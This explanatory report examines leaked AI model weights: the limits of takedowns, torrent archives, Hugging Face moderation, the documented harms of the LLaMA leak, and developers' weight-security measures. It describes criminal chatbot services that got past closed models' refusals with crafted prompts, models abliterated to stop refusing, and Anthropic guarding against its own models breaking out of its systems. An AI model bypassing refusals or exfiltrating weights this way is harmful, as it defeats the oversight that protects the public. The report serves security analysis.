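The developer has to find public copies itself. GitHub's *Guide to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* makes copyright owners responsible for investigating forks. Even Meta's notice against 403 repositories would not have covered the same files uploaded as a new project.

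Complaints can also draw attention to the files they are meant to remove. GitHub publishes the notices it receives and links to them from the pages it has disabled. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, any report of a repository on the site opens a public discussion. In one such discussion, an uploader of LLaMA 65B pointed readers to two other copies.

A model can also move from one site to another. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image models that Civitai, another model-sharing site, had banned under pressure from payment processors. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These models had not leaked, but their re-uploading resembles that of WizardLM-2, which strangers had re-uploaded after Microsoft deleted it.

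Derivatives of a leaked model are harder to find than exact copies. Hugging Face publishes checksums for the large files it hosts, so it could search for exact copies using those. The size of the site wouldn't prevent this. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reports that a security researcher scanned all 3,273,389 of its public model repositories for malware in November 2026. But to recognise a quantized or merged model, the site would need to compare the weights themselves, and the repositories in GGUF, a format popular for quantized models, held 2.56 million gigabytes of them.

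### Removing 99 per cent of the copies

A simple model shows why a very thorough recall can still fail. Suppose there are *N* public copies of a file, and the developer has a 99 per cent chance of removing each one, regardless of what happens to the others. Then:

chance that no copy is left = 0.99^*N*

| Public copies at the start | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% |
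| 100 | 1 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |

If there were 1,000 copies, each takedown would need a 99.93 per cent chance of success to give even a 50 per cent chance of removing them all. This calculation leaves out private copies, which their owners can upload later.

The remaining copies can also multiply. Suppose ten people still have the full LLaMA set, and each sends it to one other person at 5 MB a second. That takes about 13 hours and leaves 20 copies. If everyone with a copy keeps doing this, there are 1,280 copies after seven rounds, which take just under four days.

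The model generously assumes that enough people still want the file to keep sharing it, and that each removal is independent. The second assumption is wrong if most of the copies are on one website. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had 3 million open models when Nvidia announced that it was buying the company. If Hugging Face removed every copy of a model it could identify, most of the public copies might disappear at once.

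A leaked model **exists** as long as somebody has a complete copy. People have **access** to it if they can easily find and download it, and it is in **use** if they still run it. Developers can't reliably eliminate a leaked model because they can't find the private copies, but access and use can fall substantially even while copies remain.

### How torrents die

*Unraveling BitTorrent's File Unavailability* (Kaune, Cuevas Rumín and colleagues, 2009) followed 46,227 torrents published on Mininova, then the largest torrent site, and found that 38 per cent became unavailable within a month. It also tracked 832 torrents more closely to see what happened when no seeder was connected. In 86 per cent of those left without one, the remaining downloaders did not have all the pieces between them. Many gave up when their downloads stalled, which made the remaining pieces scarcer.

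Torrents often came back. In 64 per cent of cases, the file became available again because earlier seeders reconnected. A torrent that doesn't work today is therefore weak evidence that the file no longer exists.

Few of the files on Mininova can have been as large as a modern language model, which takes up much more of a volunteer's disk and internet connection. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever*, the home page of a project that makes torrents of open-weight models, lists how many people were sharing some popular ones:

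| Model | Size | Seeders |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 91 MB | 7 |
| laya | 843 MB | 9 |
| Unlimited-OCR | 6.7 GB | 7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, quantized | 12 GB | 3 |
| Ternary-Bonsai-2-27B | 54 GB | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56 GB | 7 |
| Xing4.0-29B-A4B | 62 GB | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 765 GB | 1 |

The three smallest models each had at least seven seeders, while three of the four largest had only one. The full Qwen model, however, had more seeders than its smaller quantized version. At 5 MB a second, DeepSeek's only seeder would need more than 42 hours to upload one copy. If that person disconnected, the torrent would depend on Hugging Face, which Pirate Face's torrents can also download from.

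The same page advertises links that "can never be taken down" and illustrates this with a deleted model that has 1,240 seeders, but every model in the table had fewer than ten.

### The torrent archives of 2026

Pirate Face is one of several projects that try to keep open-weight models available if their hosts remove them. Any model on Hugging Face with an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence is eligible, and the project counts more than 669,000 of them.

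Another project, llama.garden, lets users report that a torrent has no seeders, in the hope that someone with the files will reconnect. To discourage spam, the site requires the user's computer to run a calculation for about ten seconds before it publishes the request through Nostr, a network of independently run message servers. *LibreAGI, el arca de Noé de los modelos de inteligencia artificial* (Alvy, 2026) names two more archives, LLM Torrents and DrForbin.

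LibreAGI is a private archive that people join by application or invitation. Members earn credit for sharing models, at four times the basic rate if theirs is the only copy available. This rewards them for saving the models most at risk instead of the most popular ones.

On 30 November 2026, its public catalogue had 33 entries, totalling about 936 GB. *LibreAGI*, a post by 9bow (2026) on a Korean forum for AI developers, gives the most detailed description. Thirty of the entries were models from Alibaba's Qwen family or derivatives of them, and 23 were abliterated to stop them refusing requests. The largest entry was 84.5 GB. The catalogue was only about 14 per cent larger than the torrent of Llama 3.1 405B that leaked in 2024.

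LibreAGI has also planned for its own closure. Its catalogue includes the description from which each torrent's identifying hash is calculated, so if the site disappeared, someone else could set up a tracker for the same torrents and members could go on sharing the files. This would work only if members had kept their copies, because the catalogue doesn't contain any weights. The archive is better at preserving models than at giving the public access to them. While the site is running, outsiders can read the catalogue but can't easily get the files, because the torrents tell the software to look for other users only through LibreAGI's tracker.

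These projects show that volunteers can organise to keep copies of models and check that they are genuine, but not that the projects can withstand a developer's attempt to recall a leak. Every repository from which LibreAGI had taken a model was still on Hugging Face on 1 December, so nobody had yet needed the archive to replace a deleted original. The number of people sharing each model is not public.

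The archives' rules also exclude most leaks. LibreAGI accepts only models from public Hugging Face repositories with one of three open licences, and its staff review each upload. Pirate Face also requires a model to already be on Hugging Face. Both check files against the copies there. This check would show that a Miqu file matched miqudev's upload, but not that it came from Mistral.

Archives could still accept a derivative of a leaked model if it was listed under the wrong licence. 9bow found four quantized Qwen models that LibreAGI listed under Apache 2.0, although their original pages said the base model's licence applied. Two students had also labelled their merge of Miqu as Apache 2.0, so its stated licence could satisfy the archives' rules.

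### What Hugging Face removes

Access to most models depends much more on Hugging Face than on any torrent archive. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face content policy* quotes the rules in force in August 2026. The takedown procedure resembles GitHub's, and a copyright owner has 14 US business days to take legal action after a valid counter-notice. Hugging Face can also remove content or suspend accounts that break its other rules.

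That November, an account began publishing fake models that stole passwords and other credentials. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). It also disabled the five infected models found in the scan of its whole site, but people had already downloaded them 2,428 times. Faisal reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service for distributing models.

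Hugging Face was less consistent with models that people might use to attack others. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported that in July the site had more than 6,500 models labelled as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic". Its policy prohibits models designed to gain unauthorised access or write malicious code, but a model without refusals isn't necessarily designed for either.

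In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that a user called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber". A month later, Audnai still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site, which users could download after accepting some conditions. Audnai was also advertising an unrestricted version of Kimi K3.1. Other users' models for offensive hacking also remained on the site. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one.

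In July 2025, Transformer sent Hugging Face the addresses of models that appeared to break the site's rules, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn of teenage celebrities?* Hugging Face removed some of them but not all.

None of these cases involved a developer trying to recover leaked weights, so they are an imperfect guide to what would happen after a leak. But they suggest that Hugging Face can remove models within hours when it wants to, and that it doesn't necessarily remove similar models when one is reported.

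Removing a model from a popular site can be worthwhile even if copies survive elsewhere. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out a model's safeguards themselves, but that making the result freely available to everyone was different. Similarly, someone who badly wants a leaked model that has been deleted may search for a torrent and wait two days for the download, but a casual user will probably choose something else.

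### Why people stop using old models

Casual users now have plenty of alternatives to leaked models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models take about 4.4 months to match the length of tasks the best closed models can handle. If that gap holds, even the world's best model, if leaked, would soon have free competitors of similar ability. It could still attract people who wanted its style or had already built software around it.

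Most of the older leaked models get few downloads. The surviving copy of LLaMA 65B and the quantized versions of wolfram's large Miqu merges each had well under a hundred downloads a month in 2026.

The smallest LLaMA is an exception. People were still downloading jeffwan's copy of the 7B model thousands of times a month in 2025, long after they could get better models of that size legally. Some of those downloads probably came from researchers repeating earlier experiments, or from old programs that still fetched the model automatically.

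## The harm predicted and the harm found

Critics of Meta expected the LLaMA leak to bring a wave of spam, fraud and malware. More than three years later, there is no well-documented case of serious harm that depended on the leaked weights. The most troubling known use is a Chinese research project on military intelligence, whose makers could have chosen other models. But people can use a leaked model without anyone finding out, and they can do far more damage with newer models than they could with LLaMA.

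### What people expected in 2023

When LLaMA leaked, the cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people on Twitter to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing", as quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact*. According to CyberScoop, people could easily use LLaMA for spam or disinformation, but more harmful tasks would take fine-tuning and a fair amount of skill. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, worried more about unknown dangers. He wrote that nobody fully understood what these models could do, so each one that spread widely was another chance for someone to discover "a genuinely dangerous feature".

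The leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law questioned Meta about the leak in their June letter and warned of spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They compared LLaMA with ChatGPT by asking each to write a note pretending to be someone's son who needed money to get out of trouble, which ChatGPT refused to do and LLaMA did.

That result was predictable, because Meta had not trained LLaMA to refuse requests. It also showed only a modest danger, since a fraudster can write such a note by hand in five minutes. The senators' better argument was that Meta could not change the copies of LLaMA on other people's computers once misuse began. They acknowledged that criminals had already used ChatGPT for malware and phishing, but OpenAI could change ChatGPT in response.

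Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, had answered such forecasts in early March in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag*. Models only slightly weaker than LLaMA, such as GPT-J, had been free to download for years, and the only documented malicious use Kapoor and Narayanan knew of was a research study. They doubted that criminals had been using these models unnoticed, because many less sinister misuses had been noticed. Students had cheated on homework, people had flooded a science fiction magazine with chatbot-written submissions, and a university had sent its students a machine-written condolence message after a shooting.

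They also doubted that lowering the cost of producing text would help criminals much. A spammer's main problem is finding the few people who will fall for a scam. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that people should rethink the risk if reports of malicious use remained scarce over the next few months. They did see a serious danger in models that could hold a personalised conversation with a victim. This is close to what Ladish predicted, so they disagreed with him mainly about how likely it was.

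Neither side had good measurements. Even in 2026, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues wrote in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* that nobody had yet measured how far language models could help with personalised attacks on a large scale. They ran an experiment with 7,700 participants to find out.

Presser, who had helped to spread LLaMA, expected the benefits to outweigh the harm "by at least 10 to 1". This ratio was a guess, and he had a personal interest in being right. In the interview he posted as shawwn, he argued that bad actors usually lacked the talent, dedication and time to misuse a language model, but he admitted that someone could connect one to a telephone and have it try to trick grandmothers out of their bank details all day.

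### Tinder and the Alpaca demo

The senators gave two examples of trouble LLaMA had already caused. The first was that people were using it to write profiles and "automate conversations" on Tinder, but the Vice article they cited, *People Trying to Use Facebook’s Leaked AI to Improve Their Tinder Matches*, describes something much smaller.

Alfredo Ortega, a security software engineer, connected LLaMA to a chatbot on Discord, a group chat service. He invited members to help find the smallest model that could arrange a date. They gave the chatbot messages from their matches and copied its replies into Tinder by hand. Ortega thought someone would eventually automate the copying. The chatbot suggested lines such as "Hey, I like your dog" and had trouble flirting. Vice could not tell whether anyone had got a date this way, and found that GPT-4 wrote better Tinder profiles.

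The lack of rules was a large part of the appeal of Ortega's chatbot, BasedGPT. Vice's *People Used Facebook’s Leaked AI to Create a ‘Based’ Chatbot* reported that his Discord server had more than 350 members, who got the chatbot to produce racial slurs and crude jokes. If Ortega obtained his copy of LLaMA legitimately, as he said, then even BasedGPT did not depend on the leak.

The senators' second example was Alpaca, which they said Stanford had taken down because it gave incorrect information and troubling responses. Stanford closed its public demo of Alpaca on 21 March 2023, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). That was eight days after the team announced the model. Taori and colleagues admitted that their content filters were inadequate, but also said that the demo was expensive to run and had mostly served its purpose.

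The Stanford team filtered the demo's answers with OpenAI's moderation service and put a hidden statistical pattern in its text so that others could often recognise it. The team knew that anyone who trained their own version could avoid both measures. By the time the demo closed, Wang had published his Alpaca adapter for people to use at home. The model had flaws, but there is no evidence that it hurt anyone or that Stanford used leaked weights.

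### Criminal chatbot services

The best evidence about criminals comes from Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*. "Malla" is their name for a malicious service that uses a language model. They searched 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023, and found 14 such services for sale. They also tested suspicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where people share custom chatbots, by asking for malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites. Of these chatbots, 198 gave at least one usable answer.

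To find out which models these chatbots used, Lin and colleagues read source code, watched network traffic and checked the sites' own descriptions. For three services whose operators hid the model, they trained a classifier to recognise it from its answers. They identified the model in every public chatbot and in seven of the 14 services:

| Model | Services for sale | Public chatbots |
|---|---|---|
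| OpenAI's GPT-3.5 | 3 | 174 |
| OpenAI's Davinci-002 and Davinci-003 | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | 0 | 6 |
| Anthropic's Claude models | 0 | 16 |
| Pygmalion-13B, a derivative of LLaMA 13B | 0 | 2 |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored, a derivative of Llama 2 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the 205 chatbots in the table used a derivative of the first LLaMA. Both were on FlowGPT, which offered Pygmalion-13B to its users, so their makers didn't have to find a leaked copy. The service that used a Llama 2 derivative, FreedomGPT, didn't need the leak because Meta had released Llama 2 to the public.

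Most of the others used closed models that were supposed to refuse such requests. The services' makers got around the refusals with cleverly worded prompts, and Lin and colleagues collected 182 of these. Two services passed their customers' requests straight to the Davinci models without any special prompt. In the researchers' tests, the Davinci models also produced better malicious code and phishing material than Pygmalion-13B and the Llama 2 derivative. Someone selling a criminal chatbot in 2023 therefore had little reason to run LLaMA.

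The seven services with unidentified models could change this picture. They include the best known, WormGPT, whose two cryptocurrency addresses received $28,325 between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing. At least some of that income may therefore have come from defrauding buyers.

The services that worked weren't very good. Lin and colleagues asked nine of them for programs to attack two known flaws in a piece of call centre software. They got 50 programs, of which 22 compiled and none succeeded. They also had 83 people judge a mixture of emails, and these participants recognised 78 per cent of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69 per cent of those from before GPT-3.5. The participants couldn't see senders' addresses or web links, so the figures could differ in real inboxes.

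Lin and colleagues then looked for the services' output in real attacks. None of the 71 recent phishing emails or 36,343 phishing web pages they checked closely matched the samples they had generated. This is weak evidence that criminals weren't using the services, because a language model can write a different email every time. The user study and the failed attack programs are better evidence of how dangerous the services were.

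### ChatBIT, the Chinese military model

In November 2024, the Reuters article *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that six researchers had adapted one of Meta's models into ChatBIT, a model for military intelligence. Two of the researchers worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others were at two Beijing universities.

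Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) say in the abstract of their Chinese paper, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*, that they used LLaMA-13B, which belongs to the family that leaked. Reports on their work are inconsistent about which model they used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2 but cites the first model's paper.

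Zhang and colleagues built ChatBIT by fine-tuning LLaMA on about 100,000 dialogue records they had collected online. They compared its answers to military questions with those of Vicuna-13B, a general-purpose chatbot that LMSYS had also built from LLaMA. They used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE.

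These are small gains for a specialised model over one with no military training. The scores also measure similarity in wording, so a false answer can score well if it shares enough words with the correct one. Reuters reported that ChatBIT beat models "roughly 90% as capable" as ChatGPT-4, but that figure apparently comes from an informal LMSYS test that compared Vicuna with ChatGPT, not GPT-4.

Joelle Pineau of Meta told Reuters that 100,000 records were a "drop in the ocean" and questioned what the researchers had achieved. She had an interest in playing the project down, but ChatBIT's scores support her view. Zhang and colleagues hoped to extend the model from intelligence analysis to strategic planning and command decisions. It's not publicly known whether anyone put it into service.

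ChatBIT is the clearest case of the first LLaMA being used in a way Meta didn't want. Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the PLA was unauthorised. The researchers may have used a leaked copy, since Meta is unlikely to have knowingly approved the Academy of Military Science. But two of their institutions were universities, which could apply to Meta for access. Llama 2 had also been publicly available for almost a year when the paper appeared in mid-2024.

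Other Chinese defence researchers, at the state aircraft maker AVIC, did use Llama 2. They combined it with a second AI system to choose ways of jamming enemy radar, and Cheung reports that this improved scores in a simulation by about 25 to 31 per cent. Recorded Future (2025), a company that tracks security threats, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry had built intelligence tools from a mixture of models, including some from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. They would have had other models to use even if LLaMA had stayed secret.

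### How much the leak added

The harm people do with a leaked model isn't the same as the harm the leak causes, because some of them would have used another tool. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference **marginal risk**. They define it for open-weight models as the increase in risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. For a leak:

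marginal harm = harm with the leak − harm without it

Suppose scammers use a leaked model to send 1,000 letters, and 1.2 per cent of the recipients lose money, making 12 victims. Without the leak, the same scammers would have written 900 slightly worse letters by hand or with ChatGPT, and 1 per cent of the recipients would have lost money, making nine victims. The leak therefore added three victims.

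In real life, nobody can observe the second number, so estimating it means asking what else the scammers could have used. In March 2023, they had at least four alternatives to LLaMA:

- writing the text themselves
- running GPT-J, which was weaker but equally private
- tricking ChatGPT into answering
- paying for OpenAI's Davinci models, which Lin and colleagues classed as uncensored

Unlike any of these, LLaMA both wrote about as well as GPT-3 and required no account that a company could monitor or close. Llama 2 and other capable open models offered the same combination within about four and a half months, so scammers no longer needed a leaked copy.

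Kapoor and colleagues reviewed research on seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons. They found that most studies had not properly assessed the marginal risk of open models. The risk could still have been significant in some cases, and they called for better evidence. The 25 authors included Pineau and employees of GitHub and Hugging Face, whose companies benefit from open models, though most of the team worked elsewhere.

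### Whether the harm went unseen

People who think the leak did little harm can point to the test Kapoor and Narayanan set in advance. LLaMA spread as widely as anyone had feared, but the predicted wave of malicious use did not appear in the following months. Criminals could also have run LLaMA derivatives that no company could switch off, yet nearly all the services and chatbots that Lin and colleagues could identify used OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Sellers evidently found these more useful, even with the extra work of getting past refusals.

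The other side's best reply is that this evidence comes from people who advertised. Someone who runs LLaMA at home to write phishing emails doesn't post a listing or send requests that a researcher can intercept. The victim sees only an email, and investigators usually can't tell which model wrote it. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that other misuse had come to light, but many of their examples were noticed because the text was bad or there was far too much of it, and a careful criminal would avoid both mistakes.

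Using a model in private was also easy. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* describes how anyone can download Llama 2 Uncensored through Ollama, and includes a phishing email written by the model. Larger models usually write better but need more powerful computers. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that this is becoming less of an obstacle, because models with under 10 billion parameters now write well and people can cheaply adapt them. The paper is about personalised text, which was also Ladish's concern.

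Open weights can also remain in use after a company decides to end access. In January 2024, OpenAI retired its Davinci models for everyone, and three of the criminal services stopped working. FreedomGPT, which used the Llama 2 derivative, was still running in March. OpenAI didn't retire the models to stop crime, and XXXGPT, which used GPT-3.5, also survived. But OpenAI could cut off services that used its models, which it couldn't have done with a leaked model.

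The lack of evidence is a better reason to doubt large harms than small ones. If LLaMA had made a phishing campaign much more successful, the effect would probably have shown up in crime reports, even if nobody could name the model, but a few thousand better-written scam emails could easily have gone unnoticed. The leak probably did some small harm of this kind, but it is unlikely to have caused the wave that Ladish predicted.

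### What people gained

The most immediate benefit was to research. Taori and colleagues argued that academics had struggled to study assistants like ChatGPT because they had no comparable model of their own. With Alpaca, researchers could run controlled experiments on its false statements and stereotypes and try to correct them. Vicuna also became a common test subject. *Disinformation Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested it and nine other models, including GPT-4, on false stories about subjects such as the war in Ukraine and the US election.

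A downloaded model also stays the same. When OpenAI retired the Davinci models, researchers could no longer repeat experiments on them, but a copy of LLaMA still works. Kapoor and colleagues add that some studies need a model without safety filters. One such study simulated online behavior, including toxic posts that most closed models would refuse to write. They caution that weights alone aren't enough for every purpose. Tracing a model's biases to their source also requires its training data, which Meta had not released.

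For other users, the main advantage of a local model is privacy. A hospital or bank can process confidential records without sending them to an AI company, though LLaMA's non-commercial licence barred most businesses from using it. Presser wanted a model that would read his emails, make doctor's appointments and argue with his phone company about bills, and he imagined every child having an expert tutor. LLaMA was not good enough in 2023 to do all this.

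Other models soon replaced LLaMA, and anyone who discounts the leak's harm for that reason must also discount its benefits. The longest-lasting benefit was probably the software, since llama.cpp went on to run many later models, though criminals can use it too.

### Why 2023 is a poor guide to newer models

LLaMA's limited abilities probably prevented more harm than anything Meta did after the leak. It could write a plausible letter or a short program, but a person had to find the victims, send the messages and make the program work. So Presser could say that misuse took talent, dedication and time, and Kapoor and Narayanan could say that the cost of writing text wasn't what held spammers back.

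Newer systems can do some of that work. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. Attackers built it to take over other organisations' AI models and use them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency. The case doesn't involve leaked weights, but it differs greatly from 2023, when none of the attack programs that Lin and colleagues got for the call centre software worked, even though a person set up and ran each one.

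Capable models are also easier to get. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cited researchers who said China's open-weight models were closing the gap with American AI. The same month, Raj's *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* reported that AI was enabling even novices to exploit security flaws, and that experts were struggling with the risks of releasing models publicly. By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face had thousands of models that their makers advertised as not refusing requests.

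These reports are better evidence of what people can now do than of how often they do it. It's still hard to show that an attack depended on an open-weight model, for the same reasons as in 2023, but the argument that the models are too weak to matter largely no longer holds.

As free models improve, a leak also adds less. Even a very capable leaked model makes little difference if anyone can already download one as good. LLaMA was in roughly this position, since people could already pay OpenAI for something better. A leak is most dangerous when the model can do something harmful that no available model can, and its developer had relied on filters and account bans to prevent it. At the pace Mozilla estimates, free models might take about four months to catch up, but criminals could do a lot of damage in that time with an agent that can find and exploit security flaws.

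## Weight security and leak rules for today's closed models

Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on servers they control. LLaMA and Miqu leaked when people passed on files that the developer had sent out, but to leak one of these models, someone would first have to get the files off the servers. The company would then be no better able than Meta was to recover the copies. Developers have therefore worked mainly on making weights harder to steal, and new rules specify when they must report a theft.

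### What has changed since LLaMA

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND study, reported that some leading models already took up a terabyte (1,000 GB) or more, over four times as much as all the LLaMA models together. A terabyte of weights would fill thirteen 80 GB graphics cards, so running the model would take two eight-card servers. That is far beyond the laptops and gaming PCs on which hobbyists tried LLaMA, but a criminal group with money could still manage it. At the $2 an hour per card that Presser quoted in 2023, the two servers together would cost $32 an hour to rent. If the group rounded the weights from 16 bits to 4, four cards would be enough.

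The thief may also be a government. llamanon and miqudev posted their models where anyone could download them, but a government would do better to keep quiet, because it could then use the model without giving its rivals a copy or alerting the developer. Without a torrent or many derivatives, the model would spread far less than LLaMA did, but the developer might not learn of the theft for a long time. According to RAND, most intrusions by groups of this kind go on for years before anyone discovers them.

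Closed models face much the same insider risk as Miqu, whose leaker had legitimate access to the files, as do the engineers at a company that hosts its own model. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk but disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

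### RAND's five security levels

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, including password guessing, bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these against real targets. The team sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for each group. A level is the protection a system needs to stop that group, and it includes every measure from the levels below.

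| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | A measure it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try the same attack on everyone | A second login step besides the password |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stay encrypted on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only in ways that make copying hard |
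| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, in most of their standard operations | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The most capable states, in most of their top-priority operations | Weights not in public use sit on a completely isolated network |

Meta's release of LLaMA would not have met even SL1, which requires sensitive data to stay inside the organisation. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND called one of the biggest risks at that level. RAND also recommends two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail.

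In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable and thought that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. Engineers have since begun to define what it would require. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first version of a standard for AI data centres.

The levels are a rough guide, and meeting one does not guarantee security. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

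### What developers say they have reached

Anthropic has its own scale, the AI Safety Levels (ASL), whose numbers don't correspond exactly to RAND's. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, designed to stop "sophisticated non-state attackers". It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. These protections resemble RAND's SL3 against outside criminals. But SL3 also covers insiders, and Anthropic said it still had to improve its defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

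By April 2026, Anthropic had decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its Mythos model was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It now had to guard against its own models breaking out of its systems as well as ordinary theft.

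According to the blogger Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy includes SL4 in its recommendations for the industry. This recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has met SL4 itself.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, doesn't name a RAND level. OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, requires more than one person to approve access, and logs and rate-limits that access. It also cites audits and general information security standards such as ISO 27001. These measures are sensible, but an outsider can't tell from them whether OpenAI expects to stop a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

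Neither company claims in these documents to have reached SL4 or SL5. Both have good reason to keep their security details from attackers, but that secrecy also makes their claims hard for anyone else to check.

### Limits on outgoing data

A large file takes time to copy, and a developer can make it take much longer by restricting how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights. For a one-terabyte model and a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, one of RAND's examples, the calculation is:

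1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 400,000 bytes per hour = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. A 4-bit copy of a 16-bit model is only a quarter of the size, and part of a model might be dangerous by itself. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full file. The table applies several of its suggested limits to both sizes, with the fastest speed at which Presser downloaded LLaMA for comparison:

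| Limit | Full terabyte | Useful tenth (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 220 MB a second | 76 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 5 per cent of the full file a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| 1 per cent of the full file a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| 1 GB a month, for one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 GB a month each, for 50 researchers | 20 months | 2 months |

The last row covers the case where all 50 researchers conspire or an intruder has taken over all their accounts. This is why RAND recommends capping the number of accounts as well as the allowance for each.

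Output limits are hard to apply to a public chatbot, which has to send out data all day. RAND suggests that SL4 might limit everything leaving a protected site in a year to 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a terabyte model that is 50 GB a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly 4 bytes of text per token, everyone using that copy of the model would have to share about 400 tokens a second, which is very little for a popular service. A developer could raise the limit, but a thief could then get the weights out faster. RAND's experts had a "heated debate" about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

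By May 2025, Anthropic had what it called preliminary limits on how fast data could leave its systems. It could also block suspicious traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggested that someone was copying weights. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would struggle to finish before anyone noticed. In its August 2026 account, Anthropic added that its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so staff have to allow each connection deliberately. It did not publish the speed limits.

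None of this stops someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. A terabyte now fits on a USB stick, so RAND's SL4 also bans phones, laptops and USB sticks from the area around the machines.

### Whether a closed flagship has leaked

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that anyone has stolen or leaked the weights of a leading closed model. Miqu came closest, but it was an old model that Mistral had already shared with customers. A public leak of a flagship model is unlikely to have gone unnoticed, since people would spot it within hours. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to rule out secret theft, because a state could be running a stolen model now without anyone outside knowing.

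Some people have gained improper access to closed models. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks without the filters that block biological weapons requests. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of hearing about it because the contractors had only been sending requests to its servers.

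Two incidents in October 2026 prompted public statements about weights. In one, police arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October who was accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. TechSpot reported in *OpenAI employee arrested...* (October 2026) that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. The engineer pleaded not guilty, Ifeng reported in November.

"No sign" of a theft can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that the records would not have shown one. OpenAI's statement is believable mainly because a microphone in a meeting room can't pick up a terabyte of weights. It could pick up research ideas, which are much smaller. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give some of them away, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

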